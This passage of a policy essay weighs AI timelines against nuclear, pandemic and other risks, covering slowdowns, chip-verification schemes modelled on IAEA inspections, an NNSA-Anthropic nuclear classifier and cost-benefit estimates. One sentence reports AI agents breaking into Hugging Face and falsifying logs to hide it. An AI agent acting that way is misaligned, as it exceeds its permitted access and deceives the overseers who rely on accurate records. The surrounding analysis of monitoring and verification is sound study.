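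For pandemics and war, the least protected places can determine how much danger everyone faces. If twenty rich countries could produce a vaccine within 100 days, an epidemic could still begin elsewhere and kill millions before the vaccine arrived. If seven of the nine nuclear-armed states accepted AI-assisted inspections, the other two could still fight each other. Climate change is similar, because carbon dioxide from a country that keeps its coal plants warms the whole planet. Asteroids are an exception, because one country with good telescopes and a working spacecraft can protect everyone. An uneven transition might therefore deal with asteroids long before nuclear weapons.

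Bertrand Russell's failed prediction of 1951 shows why it is risky to ignore this possibility. He predicted that the nuclear age would bring extinction, barbarism or world government, which closely resemble the futures people now imagine for AI. He did not foresee that the danger would continue for the rest of the century while most of life went on. Anyone who had abandoned slow projects because of his prediction would have missed achievements such as the eradication of smallpox, which the World Health Organization declared in 1980 after intensifying its campaign in 1967.

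Russell may still have been right about the size of the danger. If the risk of nuclear war was 0.5% a year, there was a 78% chance of getting from 1951 to 2000 without one, and even at 2% a year the chance was 37%. He was mistaken to assume that the danger had to end, one way or another, by a particular date.

### Calls to slow AI down

The window could also lengthen because people choose to slow AI development. In 2026 about 1,337 employees of AI companies, including co-founders and chief scientists, signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the means to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to Clark, the Anthropic co-founder who writes Import AI. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Clark has written that more time would probably be good, but that development continues because there is no coordinated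 global slowdown.

Pauses by single companies lengthen the window much less. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in the summer of 2026. Even if that had delayed transformative AI by the full two weeks, it would have raised the chance of a nuclear war before AI arrives by only about 0.02 percentage points. It may not have delayed AI at all, because other companies kept working. A slowdown would have to last for years and include the main competitors to make a real difference to other risks.

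### State risks and step risks

Whether such a slowdown would make humanity safer depends on how each danger changes with time. Stephen McAleese examined this in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022), using a distinction from Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. A **state risk**, such as an asteroid impact or nuclear war, comes from remaining in a dangerous situation, so it grows with the time spent there. A **step risk** comes with a particular transition, such as creating the first superintelligence. Delaying the step doesn't by itself increase the risk, and may reduce it if people use the time to prepare.

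McAleese guessed that superintelligence created in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe. He also guessed that each year of alignment research would lower that chance by one percentage point, so solving the problem would take about 50 years. Using Ord's estimates from *The Precipice*, he put the combined existential risk from nuclear war, environmental damage, natural pandemics and other natural hazards at 0.003% a year. On these figures, a year's delay would remove about 300 times as much risk as it added.

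Other new technologies make the comparison closer. Ord's estimates for engineered pandemics and other man-made dangers, including unforeseen ones, add up to about 8% over a century. McAleese treats these as step risks too. Spread evenly, they come to about 0.08 percentage points a year, less than a tenth of the yearly reduction he expects from research. But if the whole 8% fell within a ten-year delay, it would cancel most of the ten-point reduction from research.

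McAleese's strongest argument for hurrying is that humanity might do better to build superintelligence first and use it to manage the other dangerous technologies. But building it sooner leaves less time for alignment research. He prefers to slow down all the dangerous technologies together while speeding up protective ones, though he admits that governments would find this hard to coordinate.

Engineered pandemics don't fit the distinction between state risks and transition risks very well. Once many people can make a dangerous virus, the risk continues every year until somebody builds good defences, much like a state risk. A pause in training new AI models wouldn't remove it, since people could still use the models that companies had already published.

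A reviewer of McAleese's report was very sceptical that alignment research would progress at a constant rate. Reducing the risk from 2% to 1% may be far harder than reducing it from 50% to 49%. McAleese answered that a growing number of researchers, and a clearer idea of what dangerous systems will look like, could make up for diminishing returns. His second point implies that a year gained shortly before the dangerous step is probably worth more than one gained decades earlier. He later added a version of his graph in which progress slows.

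The reviewer also doubted the model's assumption that aligned AI would reduce all other risks to zero. If nuclear danger would continue even after aligned AI arrived, a delay would add less danger than McAleese thought.

### What a delay would have to achieve

At Aldred's 0.5% a year, a two-year delay adds two years in which there is a 1.0% chance of a nuclear war, and a ten-year delay adds ten years in which there is a 4.9% chance. The existential cost depends on how much damage the war would do. Let *q* be the chance of war during the delay, and let *L* be the share of the long-term future that a war would destroy, calculated with the formula for war during the AI transition. If survivors of the war gain nothing from the delay, the delay is worthwhile when it reduces the risk from AI by more than

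*q* · *L* / (1 − *q*).

The table starts from Ord's 20% risk from AI and assumes that the arrival of AI ends the nuclear danger.

| Annual hazard and effect of a war | *L* | Reduction needed for a 2-year delay | Reduction needed for a 10-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5%; 2% chance of permanent ruin | 1.6% | 0.02 points | 0.08 points |
| 0.5%; the same, and the later AI risk rises to 30% | 11.4% | 0.11 points | 0.59 points |
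| 0.5%; 30% chance of permanent ruin | 24% | 0.24 points | 1.2 points |
| 5%; 2% chance of permanent ruin, and the later AI risk rises to 30% | 11.4% | 1.2 points | 7.6 points |

At McAleese's rate of one point a year, research would remove two points of risk in two years and ten points in ten years, enough to justify the delay in every row. A more cautious assumption is that research removes 2% of the remaining risk each year, which matches his rate at the start but allows for diminishing returns. If the risk starts at 20%, this removes 0.8 points in two years and 3.7 points in ten. The delay is still clearly worthwhile in the first three rows, but not in the last.

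The last row uses the tenfold rise in the hazard that Cotton-Barratt considered possible. Assuming this for a whole decade is pessimistic but not absurd, because enforcing a slowdown could itself cause crises between governments that suspect each other of cheating. If work on nuclear risk cut the annual hazard from 5% to 2.5%, a ten-year delay would need to remove only 3.3 points of AI risk to be worthwhile. Under the cautious assumption, it would remove 3.7. People who want to slow AI down therefore have a strong reason to support work on nuclear war, particularly on preventing crises between the countries that would have to agree to the slowdown.

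The calculation leaves out engineered pandemics. Ord's estimate of one in 30 over a century would add about 0.3 percentage points over ten years if the risk were constant, and more if it peaked during the delay. The calculation also assumes that only war could make AI more dangerous during the delay. McAleese worries that hardware would keep getting cheaper during a pause, so that many more groups could afford to build a superintelligence when it ended, including some that couldn't afford a safety team. A slowdown that also covered the most advanced chips would reduce this problem but be harder to negotiate.

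### What a slowdown does for other work

A successful slowdown makes work on other risks more valuable, mainly because the work has more time to reduce risk before transformative AI arrives. If AI is five years away, a project that needs four years to start working is useful for one year. A two-year delay raises that to three years, and a ten-year delay raises it to 11. Even a 20% chance of a ten-year delay, with no delay otherwise, triples the project's expected useful life to three years.

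A smaller second effect is that if the delay makes AI safer, the people whom nuclear work protects are more likely to have a long future. In the model from the nuclear case, removing a tenth of the nuclear risk is worth 40 units when AI is five years away. Suppose a ten-year delay lowers the risk from AI from 20% to 16.3%. The nuclear work is then worth about 126 units, while the value of removing a tenth of the AI risk falls from about 20,000 to about 16,300. With Ord's figures, removing a tenth of the AI risk is still worth about 130 times as much as removing a tenth of the nuclear risk, down from 500 times.

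A ten-year delay would give governments time to guard against pandemics by replacing old respirators, putting ultraviolet lamps in many more buildings and preparing vaccine factories. More of the benefits of today's emissions cuts would also come before transformative AI does. None of these risks would go away on its own while AI development was on hold, and today's AI can't negotiate an arms treaty or replace a steelworks.

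A long delay would also be a reason to reconsider deferring some work. In one version of the volcano example, waiting five years for AI gave up $2.9 million of protection to save $9 million. Waiting 15 years would give up $8.8 million of protection, almost as much as the $9 million saved. A foundation that supports a long pause in AI should therefore be more willing to pay volcanologists to start now.

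## Moving nuclear and biosecurity expertise towards AI

An international slowdown in AI would last only if governments could check that their rivals weren't cheating. Nuclear specialists have worked on this kind of verification for more than fifty years, and biosecurity specialists know which skills a chatbot would have to teach before it became dangerous. Some people therefore propose that these specialists shift to AI and apply what they already know. A researcher who is drafting a missile treaty, for example, might instead help design a treaty on AI chips.

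Moving a nuclear or biosecurity expert to AI makes sense if she knows something that people in AI don't, and if passing it on takes more than a few conversations.

### Nuclear officials and Claude

In the best-documented case, staff at the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) began testing Anthropic's Claude models in April 2024 to see whether they would reveal dangerous information, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). The NNSA maintains American nuclear warheads. Its staff knew which nuclear questions were dangerous, which Anthropic couldn't easily have learned by itself because much of the relevant information is secret.

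After a year of testing, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of warning signs that separate questions about weapons from questions about energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* describes how the company turned the list into a classifier, a program that labels conversations as harmless or concerning. Because the NNSA couldn't share its secrets and Anthropic wouldn't share its users' conversations, they tested the classifier on artificial prompts, more than 300 of them according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*.

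The classifier caught 94.8% of the weapons prompts, raised no false alarms, and labelled 96.2% of all the prompts correctly. These figures imply that only about a quarter of the prompts, or roughly 80, were harmless. Even with no false alarms in 80 harmless prompts, the true false-alarm rate could be nearly 4%. If it is 1%, and 10 out of every 10,000 conversations about nuclear subjects are concerning, the classifier would catch nine or ten of those and also flag about 100 harmless ones. In real use it did flag some harmless conversations about events in the Middle East, though a second tool that reviews flagged conversations together identified the mistake.

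The classifier also caught Anthropic's testers, who didn't know it was running. But neither organisation has published an estimate of how much it reduces the chance that someone builds a bomb. The effect may be small, since a bomb also needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which a chatbot can't supply. The work was cheap, though, and Anthropic planned to share its approach through an industry body with other developers, who could then build similar tools without the NNSA having to repeat its work.

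### Biosecurity specialists as testers

Biosecurity specialists have probably influenced AI companies more. The non-profit SecureBio helped create the Virology Capabilities Test. SecureBio's *2025 in Review* describes a shift from testing whether a model knows biology to testing whether it makes people more able to cause harm. Tests of this kind contributed to the developers' decisions in 2025 to strengthen their precautions, but that doesn't show how much safer anyone became, especially as the laboratory trial found little benefit to beginners.

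The Nuclear Threat Initiative's AIxBio Global Forum has a less direct influence. NTI's *Reducing AIxBio Risks* explains that the forum brings together policymakers, AI developers and biosecurity experts because they had little shared understanding of the risks and no guidelines for preventing misuse. One of its working groups covers AI tools for biological design. NTI launched another with the Chinese organisation Concordia AI to improve tests of models' biological abilities. This second group includes experts from China, the European Union and Britain, according to NTI's *Artificial Intelligence*.

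So far the forum has mainly produced statements, recommendations and regular reviews of new technology. In her introduction to the spring 2026 review, Teran (2026) concludes that progress is outpacing governance, and notes that AI coding tools have opened computational biology to a much wider group of researchers. NTI has not published evidence that any government or company acted differently because of the forum. The forum's most valuable product may be contact between Chinese and Western experts, which would be hard to measure.

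### AI in nuclear command

Some nuclear specialists work on AI without leaving their field. Their best-known result came in November 2024, when the American and Chinese governments agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. Jake Sullivan, the US national security adviser at the time, told the Los Angeles Times that the accord was "a breaking of the seal" (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026). But the accord doesn't include inspections, and neither government is likely to open its command systems to the other, so outsiders can't tell whether it changed anything.

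The accord may also be too narrow. Isabelle Williams argues in NTI's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* that AI is already entering intelligence analysis, targeting and the tools that leaders use to compare their options. A president could keep sole authority over a launch and still act on a false warning from software. Williams wants every nuclear-armed state to conduct fail-safe reviews, which are independent checks of how well its nuclear systems resist accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use. Past reviews could assume that equipment mostly behaves as its designers intended and that engineers can test it adequately, but both assumptions may fail for AI.

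She adds that most people who build advanced AI don't understand nuclear operations, and many nuclear officials don't understand advanced AI. The Institute for Security and Technology, a Californian non-profit, now runs a programme that teaches mid-career national security staff about AI. Murphy spent a week with its first group in the San Francisco Bay Area, then urged AI developers and nuclear policymakers to learn each other's subjects in *Two Black Boxes*. It is too early to know what the participants will do with the training. But if AI makes nuclear war more likely, their work would reduce nuclear risk directly, even if it did nothing else for AI safety.

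### How nuclear inspections work

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries without nuclear weapons don't use material from power stations and laboratories to make them. Baker (2023) explains the four main steps of this system in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*.

1. Each government declares the facilities that hold nuclear material and gives the IAEA their designs.
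2. Operators keep accounts of the material that enters, leaves and remains in each part of a facility.
3. Inspectors compare the accounts with the material. Rough measurements of many containers would reveal a large theft from a few of them, and precise measurements of a random sample would reveal small thefts from many. Seals and cameras show whether anyone has opened a container since the last visit.
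4. If something doesn't match, the IAEA asks for an explanation, a new count or wider access. It can report serious cases to the UN Security Council, and governments then decide what to do.

IAEA inspectors try to detect the loss of enough material for a bomb, which the agency puts at 8 kilograms of plutonium, before anyone could build one. They usually visit every one, three or twelve months, depending on the material, and aim for at least a 90% chance of detecting a theft of the most sensitive kinds. The IAEA's verification budget was about $150 million in 2022, less than donors gave to AI safety in 2025.

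Secret facilities are the system's main weakness. Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria built some that the original inspections missed, and Iraq came close to making a bomb. In response, governments negotiated the Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors visit almost any location at 24 hours' notice and take samples that can reveal traces of nuclear material. Inspectors still rely heavily on tips from national intelligence agencies to know where to look.

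As far as anyone knows, no country has acquired nuclear weapons while it belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, although seven tried. North Korea left the treaty before acquiring them. Countries that accept the Additional Protocol have an even better record, but hardly any of them have tried to cheat, so the protocol is largely untested.

### What could carry over to AI chips

Developers train the largest AI models on thousands of specialised chips, which inspectors could count much as they count nuclear fuel rods. Baker therefore thinks a similar inspection system could check whether developers follow rules on large training runs.

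| Nuclear practice | Possible counterpart for AI | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Governments declare facilities and material | Governments declare data centres and chips | Companies have already sold many chips without a register |
| Inspectors count material and test a sample | Inspectors check serial numbers and test a sample of chips | Showing that nobody has altered a chip |
| Seals, cameras and guarded exits | Cameras pointed at chips, and jointly monitored entrances | Owners fear spying and sabotage |
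| Measurements show what the material is | Logs, power meters and repeated calculations show what the chips did | Engineers still have to develop secure methods |
| Intelligence tips and short-notice visits | The same | Small or scattered data centres are easier to hide |

Random sampling would work well. If 5% of the chips in a data centre were missing or altered, inspectors who checked 45 at random would have a 90% chance of finding at least one, whether the centre held 10,000 chips or a million. If only 0.5% were missing, which would still be 5,000 chips in the million-chip centre, they would need to check about 460. Inspectors would also have to visit more often than they visit many nuclear sites, because a company can finish a large training run in a few months.

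Joint monitoring of data-centre entrances is the easy part of verifying an AI agreement, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates it as highly feasible within two years. American and Soviet monitors did something similar at missile factories, where they lived near the site and examined anything leaving that was large enough to contain a banned missile. That precedent is only partly encouraging, since negotiators left such monitoring out of New START, reportedly because it was expensive and not very useful.

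Establishing what the chips are doing is much harder. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes six layers of checks, some built into chips and others separate from them. In one layer, the owner declares every large calculation, secure chips repeat a sample of them to check that the results match, and power meters show whether the declared work accounts for the site's electricity use. If a site draws enough electricity for 100,000 busy chips but declares work for only 70,000, the owner has to explain the difference.

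A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would let inspectors limit how fast chips exchange data. Large training runs need thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, while answering users' questions requires far less data exchange, so the limit would obstruct training without affecting most ordinary use. The draft cites the IAEA's growing use of round-the-clock surveillance as a precedent.

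*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) objects that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that any trained expert can check, and that AI has no equivalent test for harmful behaviour. This is a serious problem for a treaty that bans dangerous abilities, but a smaller one for a treaty that limits computing power, since chips and electricity can be physically measured. But computing power is only a rough guide to danger, and governments would have to keep lowering the limit as developers learn to do more with the same chips.

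Baker thinks the challenges would be no worse than those nuclear inspectors overcame, provided that engineers first develop affordable ways to inspect chips without exposing the data on them, and that governments start a limited system they can expand later. He accepts that governments are probably less willing to put up with costly inspections for AI than they were for nuclear weapons.

### Pandemic rules and crisis channels

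Governments could write a test for reporting AI incidents like the one they already use for disease outbreaks. Under the International Health Regulations, a government must notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours of judging that an outbreak might become an international emergency. It must report any outbreak that meets at least two of four criteria: it is serious, it is unusual, it could spread abroad, or it might lead to restrictions on travel or trade.

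Countries might still hide an incident to protect their reputation or their companies. In health, pathogen surveillance helps with this problem because a laboratory abroad can find a virus in travellers or wastewater even if the first country hides the outbreak. For AI, the nearest equivalent is probably reports from the victims of cyberattacks.

The pandemic agreement of 2025 is a less useful model. It took more than three years to negotiate, and governments postponed the details of how to share pathogen samples and the vaccines made from them. The United States also left the talks before they finished. An AI agreement without it would mean little, since many of the leading developers are based there.

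Crisis channels can start sooner because governments give up less to set them up. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold talks on the risks and benefits of advanced AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes nearly identical statements from the two governments, except that the US statement says "super intelligence" where the Chinese one says AI. But according to *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (InfoCom, 2026), a Greek news report, the governments gave no starting date and did not define which incidents count or what they would tell each other.

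Nuclear specialists could help to fill these gaps. American and Russian officials have for decades exchanged standard messages about missile launches through centres staffed day and night. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that the new channel would probably need dedicated technical staff and an agreed threshold for sending a warning. Each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents.

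That requirement has no close nuclear parallel, because a government normally knows when it has launched a missile but may not know what a company's AI agents are doing. When nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, they tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, so even the company might not have known at once what to report.

The talks have moved slowly. According to people who attended in 2024, Chinese officials dismissed American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the conversation to export controls. Sullivan thinks they see any American proposal to limit a technology as a trap. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that by 10 November 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before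 release. Nine days later, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. Neither leader announced a way to check this, which was also true of the 2024 accord.

### Limits of the nuclear analogy

Stealing a kilogram of plutonium leaves a gap in the accounts, but copying an AI model doesn't, because the original stays in place. Inspectors can therefore do much more before and during training than after copies have spread. Goldsmith, a specialist in AI governance at the University of Technology Sydney, argues that the United States and China both have an interest in jointly managing the biological risk from openly published models. They could agree to restrict future releases, but they couldn't recall models that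 have already been published.

Private companies also lead AI development, whereas governments built the first nuclear weapons. The IAEA already inspects commercial power stations, so this difference matters less for inspections than it might seem. Governments would still have to require access by law, and companies would resist anything that exposed their models to competitors.

Time is a more serious obstacle. The IAEA began work in 1957, but governments didn't agree on the Additional Protocol until 1997. The treaty banning all nuclear tests still isn't in force, though its global network of sensors has been under construction for more than two decades. But politics caused much of the delay. The Soviet Union refused inspections in the missile agreements of 1972, then accepted them in a treaty signed in 1987, and inspectors arrived within weeks of that treaty taking effect. An AI agreement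 could also move quickly if governments wanted one, but at present the American government doesn't. In Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules that he said could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

Detecting a violation doesn't end it, either. The United States accused Russia of secretly developing a missile that the 1987 treaty banned, and withdrew from the treaty as a result.

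Nuclear experience could also lead specialists to look for the wrong kind of danger. Stanford FSI's *Today's AI Threat* compares AI with nuclear winter, whose harms would spread unpredictably through connected systems. It warns that comparing AI with a nuclear attack encourages the all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race so dangerous. Someone trained to prevent a single launch might design a good crisis hotline but overlook damage that builds up over years. People who study famine after a war, or the spread of disease, may adapt more easily.

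### What the old fields would lose

Suppose nuclear policy has 300 independent specialists and 30 of them move to AI safety, which had about 1,100 people in 2025. If each doubling of a field's size does as much good as the previous one, nuclear policy loses about 15% of the value of a doubling, while AI safety gains about 4%. The move does more good than harm only if doubling the number of AI safety specialists is worth at least four times as much as doubling the number in nuclear policy.

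A longtermist who accepts Ord's estimates would easily believe that. But the calculation assumes that a nuclear specialist is as useful in AI safety as the people already there. She is likely to be if her knowledge is scarce there, as the NNSA's was, but much less likely to be once someone has passed it on, because AI companies don't need many people to write the same list of warning signs.

An organisation can also claim to have moved into AI without changing what it does. AI safety has far more new money than nuclear policy, so an organisation that wants to keep its staff has a strong reason to add "AI" to its next proposal. Nobody seems to have measured how common this is. A funder can guard against it by asking what the project would do differently if AI were not involved, and who would use the result. The NNSA's work easily passes this test because Anthropic was waiting for the list,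 but a conference on "AI and arms control" with the same speakers and agenda as last year's arms control conference would fail it.

Most of the knowledge in these examples would still exist without donors. The American government will employ weapons experts anyway, and the IAEA trains its own inspectors. Baker's knowledge of how inspections work came mainly from a textbook and treaty texts. An AI organisation can usually hire or consult a few specialists when producing a classifier, a benchmark or an inspection manual.

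Trust and practical experience are harder to replace. A negotiator who has persuaded a suspicious government to admit inspectors knows things that aren't in the treaty, and her contacts in Beijing or Moscow may not talk to her successor. Paying 20 such people $200,000 a year each would cost $20 million over five years. With a 10% chance of serious negotiations on AI in that time, the money is well spent if having them ready for those negotiations would be worth at least $200 million. That seems plausible when donors may be giving AI safety about $1 billion a year. But this argument only supports keeping about 20 people, and the case for employing the rest still depends on the danger of nuclear war and pandemics.

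## Catastrophe prevention justified by present lives alone

Nuclear war and engineered pandemics could kill billions of people who are alive now, so preventing them matters a great deal even if the far future gets no special weight. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley work out whether the US government should spend more on prevention if it counts only American lives. At the time, Shulman was an adviser to Open Philanthropy and Thornley was a philosopher at Oxford.

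### The calculation for the United States

They count only disasters that would kill at least five billion people, a much higher threshold than most definitions of a global catastrophe use. The calculation has six steps.

1. **Risk this century.** They take Ord's estimates of 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. If the three are independent, the chance of avoiding all of them is 0.9 × 0.97 × 0.95, or 83%, which leaves a 17% chance of at least one.
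2. **Risk this decade.** If every decade is equally dangerous, the figure is 1.85%.
3. **Risk to each American.** A disaster that killed five billion out of nine billion people would kill an average person with a probability of 5/9. That gives each American about a 1% chance of dying this way within ten years, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.
4. **Lives saved.** They assume that a programme of prevention would cut the decade's risk by 0.1 percentage points. In expectation, this saves 181,500 American lives.
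5. **Value.** At $7 million a life, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. Discounting it at 7% a year, as if it all arrived at the end of the decade, reduces it to $646 billion.
6. **Cost.** They expect the programme to cost less than $400 billion, so it passes.

The $7 million is a "value of a statistical life", meaning the amount a group of people would together pay to prevent one expected death among them. If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, the value is $7 million. American agencies estimate it mainly from the extra wages workers demand for dangerous jobs. Shulman and Thornley used the bottom of the official range for 2021. The US Department of Transportation's main figure was $11.8 million that year and is $14.2 million for 2025.

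The fourth step is the weakest. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining a thousand worlds like ours and suggesting that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of them. This modest-sounding claim is a judgement, and they offer no direct evidence for it. They think a reduction of 0.5 percentage points is a better guess. The programme would break even at about 0.06 points, or a thirtieth of the total risk.

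Biodefence accounts for almost $300 billion of the roughly $320 billion in itemised costs. It includes better protective equipment, prototype vaccines and a network to look for new pathogens in wastewater. Nuclear measures and AI safety get up to $10 billion each. Leaving out the AI work therefore saves very little money, but it reduces the risk that the programme addresses from 1.85% to 0.81%. The rest of the programme would have to remove about 7% of that smaller risk to justify its cost, so someone who doubts the AI part can't simply assume that the programme would still reduce risk by the original 0.1 percentage points.

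### Nuclear and pandemic programmes on their own

The nuclear measures include taking American land-based missiles off hair-trigger alert, giving the IAEA more capacity for inspections, and keeping AI out of nuclear command. The table shows the same calculation for these measures alone, assuming they remove 1% of the risk of full-scale nuclear war.

| Step | Nuclear measures |
|---|---|
| Risk of full-scale war over the decade | 0.51% |
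| Reduction in that risk | 0.0051 points |
| American lives saved, in expectation | about 9,400 |
| Value at $7 million a life | $66 billion |
| Value after discounting | $33 billion |
| Cost | at most $10 billion |

The measures would break even by removing 0.3% of the risk. If a full-scale war killed two billion people instead of five billion, the measures would need to remove 0.75%. Shulman expects nuclear winter to kill fewer people than some published estimates suggest, though still billions. But American cities would be targets, so an American's risk is probably above the world average.

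The bigger doubt is whether the measures would reduce the risk at all. Shulman and Thornley acknowledge that experts disagree about the measures' likely effects. Suppose there is a 60% chance that they cut the risk by 1% and a 40% chance that they raise it by 1%. The expected reduction is then only 0.2%, and the programme fails the cost-benefit test. Better research on which measures work could easily be worth more than a larger budget for all of them.

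The case for pandemic spending can rest on the risk of another pandemic as bad as COVID-19 alone. By one estimate, COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Pandemics that bad have happened about once a century, so the annual risk is around 1%. Cutting it to 0.8% would be worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than the biodefence measures would cost. Removing a fifth of the risk is a much more demanding target than the one for nuclear war, but the $16 trillion estimate may be too low, because it assumed 625,000 American deaths and the confirmed total is over 1.2 million.

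### Moral grounds other than longtermism

Ordinary cost-benefit analysis is based on what people would pay for their own safety, so even a selfish taxpayer could accept the result. About 80% of the American years of life saved in 2035 would go to people who were already alive in 2025. The benefit from those years alone is $517 billion, well above the cost. American presidents since Ronald Reagan have required agencies to test major regulations this way, and courts have struck down some rules that did badly. Officials would only have to apply this familiar method to a danger they have mostly ignored.

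A government also has a duty to protect the people it taxes and governs. This duty is a better reason than willingness to pay in one respect, because poor people can't pay much for safety but have the same claim to protection. It also explains why a government might give its own citizens priority. But it doesn't settle how much protection is enough, so officials would still need a way to compare a pandemic programme with hospitals or flood defences.

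Someone who cares equally about everyone now alive would also count the roughly 95% of humanity outside the United States. The programme then saves about five million lives in expectation. International cooperation also looks much better, because a measure that cost $1 trillion and cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points would be too expensive for the United States alone but could be a bargain for a group of countries that shared the bill.

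None of these grounds depends on human extinction being worse than the deaths it would involve. Someone who isn't a longtermist could still think it is worse, because extinction would also end everything that earlier generations built and handed down.

Shulman and Thornley prefer ordinary cost-benefit analysis for governments partly because longtermism would require too much of them. If the loss of future generations would be an overwhelming moral disaster, a government should cut pensions and medical care to fund tiny reductions in existential risk. Voters would remove a government that tried. This is a good reason for governments not to rely on longtermism, but it doesn't show that longtermism is false, and it doesn't apply to private donors, who don't have to win elections.

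### How AI timelines change the value of a life saved

Saving someone from a nuclear war in 2028 gives her fewer extra years if AI kills everyone in 2032, but it could give her far more if AI goes well and cures ageing. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers both possibilities for people who already exist. He assumes that the average person has 40 years left without superintelligence. If medicine could keep everyone's annual risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years.

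His model also shows what a death today costs. Let AI arrive in *t* years and cause an immediate human extinction with probability *d*. Until then people die at a constant rate of 1/40 a year, and survivors of a successful transition can expect *L* more years. The expected remaining life of a person saved today is

40 · (1 − e^(−*t*/40)) + e^(−*t*/40) · (1 − *d*) · *L*.

The table uses Ord's 20% for *d*. The last column discounts later years by 3% annually, which reduces the value of the 40 years without AI to the equivalent of 18 years.

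| Years until AI | AI doesn't lengthen lives (*L* = 40) | *L* = 60 | *L* = 1,400 | *L* = 1,400, discounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33 | 47 | 993 | 24 |
| 15 | 35 | 45 | 782 | 22 |
| 50 | 38 | 42 | 349 | 19 |

A short AI timeline makes saving someone today slightly less valuable if AI wouldn't lengthen lives, but more valuable if it would, because that person is more likely to live until it arrives. In that case, someone who dies just before successful AI arrives could lose a thousand years of life. How much this matters depends heavily on the discount rate. At 3%, saving a life five years before AI arrives is worth only about a third more than it would be without AI.

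The prospect of longer lifespans doesn't make nuclear work more attractive than other ways of saving lives, because someone who avoids dying of malaria or a heart attack in 2028 has the same chance of reaching the new medicine as someone who avoids dying in a war. Longer lifespans also raise the value of preventing an AI catastrophe, since everyone alive would lose those extra years.

AI work has a much smaller advantage over nuclear work when only present lives count. On Ord's figures, with AI five years away, removing a tenth of the AI risk is worth about 5,000 times as much to a longtermist as removing a tenth of the nuclear risk. For someone who counts only people now alive, the ratio is roughly 180. A full-scale nuclear war would kill more than half of humanity but probably not end civilisation, so it is much closer to an AI catastrophe in present lives lost than in its effect on the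 long-term future.

Short timelines still favour AI work. Shulman and Thornley spread Ord's 10% estimate evenly over a century, which gives AI only about a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe this decade. A government that expected transformative AI within five years, with a 20% chance of disaster, would use a figure about twenty times higher, but its figures for nuclear war and pandemics might not change.

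Official calculations currently leave out remaining years of life almost entirely. In 2024 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission began valuing a child's life at twice an adult's, but it returned to a single figure for all ages in February 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *Kids' Lives No Longer Double-Worth*. An agency that uses one figure per life would assign the same value to saving people whether they could expect to live five more years or a thousand.

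Timelines also matter less for benefits that arrive quickly. Suppose the biodefence measures take a year to set up, then reduce the risk of a pandemic like COVID-19 until AI makes them unnecessary. To cover their cost, they have to cut the annual risk by about 0.21 percentage points if the programme runs for ten years in total, or 0.25 if it runs for only five. The figures are close because most of the money goes on annual running costs, which stop when the programme does.

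### Whether present people should want AI sooner

Bostrom's assumptions lead to a much more controversial conclusion about AI itself. If the choice is between launching superintelligence now and never launching it, launching it raises average life expectancy as long as the risk of extinction, *d*, is below 97%, because (1 − *d*) × 1,400 is then more than 40. If AI would extend life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the risk would have to be below 33%.

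About 170,000 people die every day, so waiting for AI to become safer also means losing people whom earlier AI might have saved. In Bostrom's simplest timing model, no delay is justified if the risk is 20% and falls by 2% of its remaining value each year. At the same rate of progress, a longtermist could justify a ten-year delay unless the danger of war rose sharply. People who agree about every risk can therefore disagree about whether to lengthen the exposure window if they differ on whose lives to count.

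Life expectancy is a poor guide to what people would choose. Bostrom admits that few would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying at once. When his models include this risk aversion, discounting, and faster safety research once the final system exists, the best choice is often to pause for months or a few years just before deployment. He also expects that if death rates change sharply around that time, they will probably rise, because new weapons can spread faster than new medicines can pass clinical trials. This is a reason to keep any pause short, but it also means work on pandemics and war could save more lives during one.

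Bostrom says that his analysis doesn't support any particular policy by itself, but his critics think it encourages recklessness. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the case for accelerating AI abhorrent in present circumstances. One commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* complains that the calculation assumes away almost every moral and practical problem. Bostrom replied that concern for existing people might be one part of a more plausible moral view, and that he wasn't defending it as the whole truth. His reply is reasonable, but it makes the 97% threshold a very weak reason to hurry.

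### Cheaper ways to save lives

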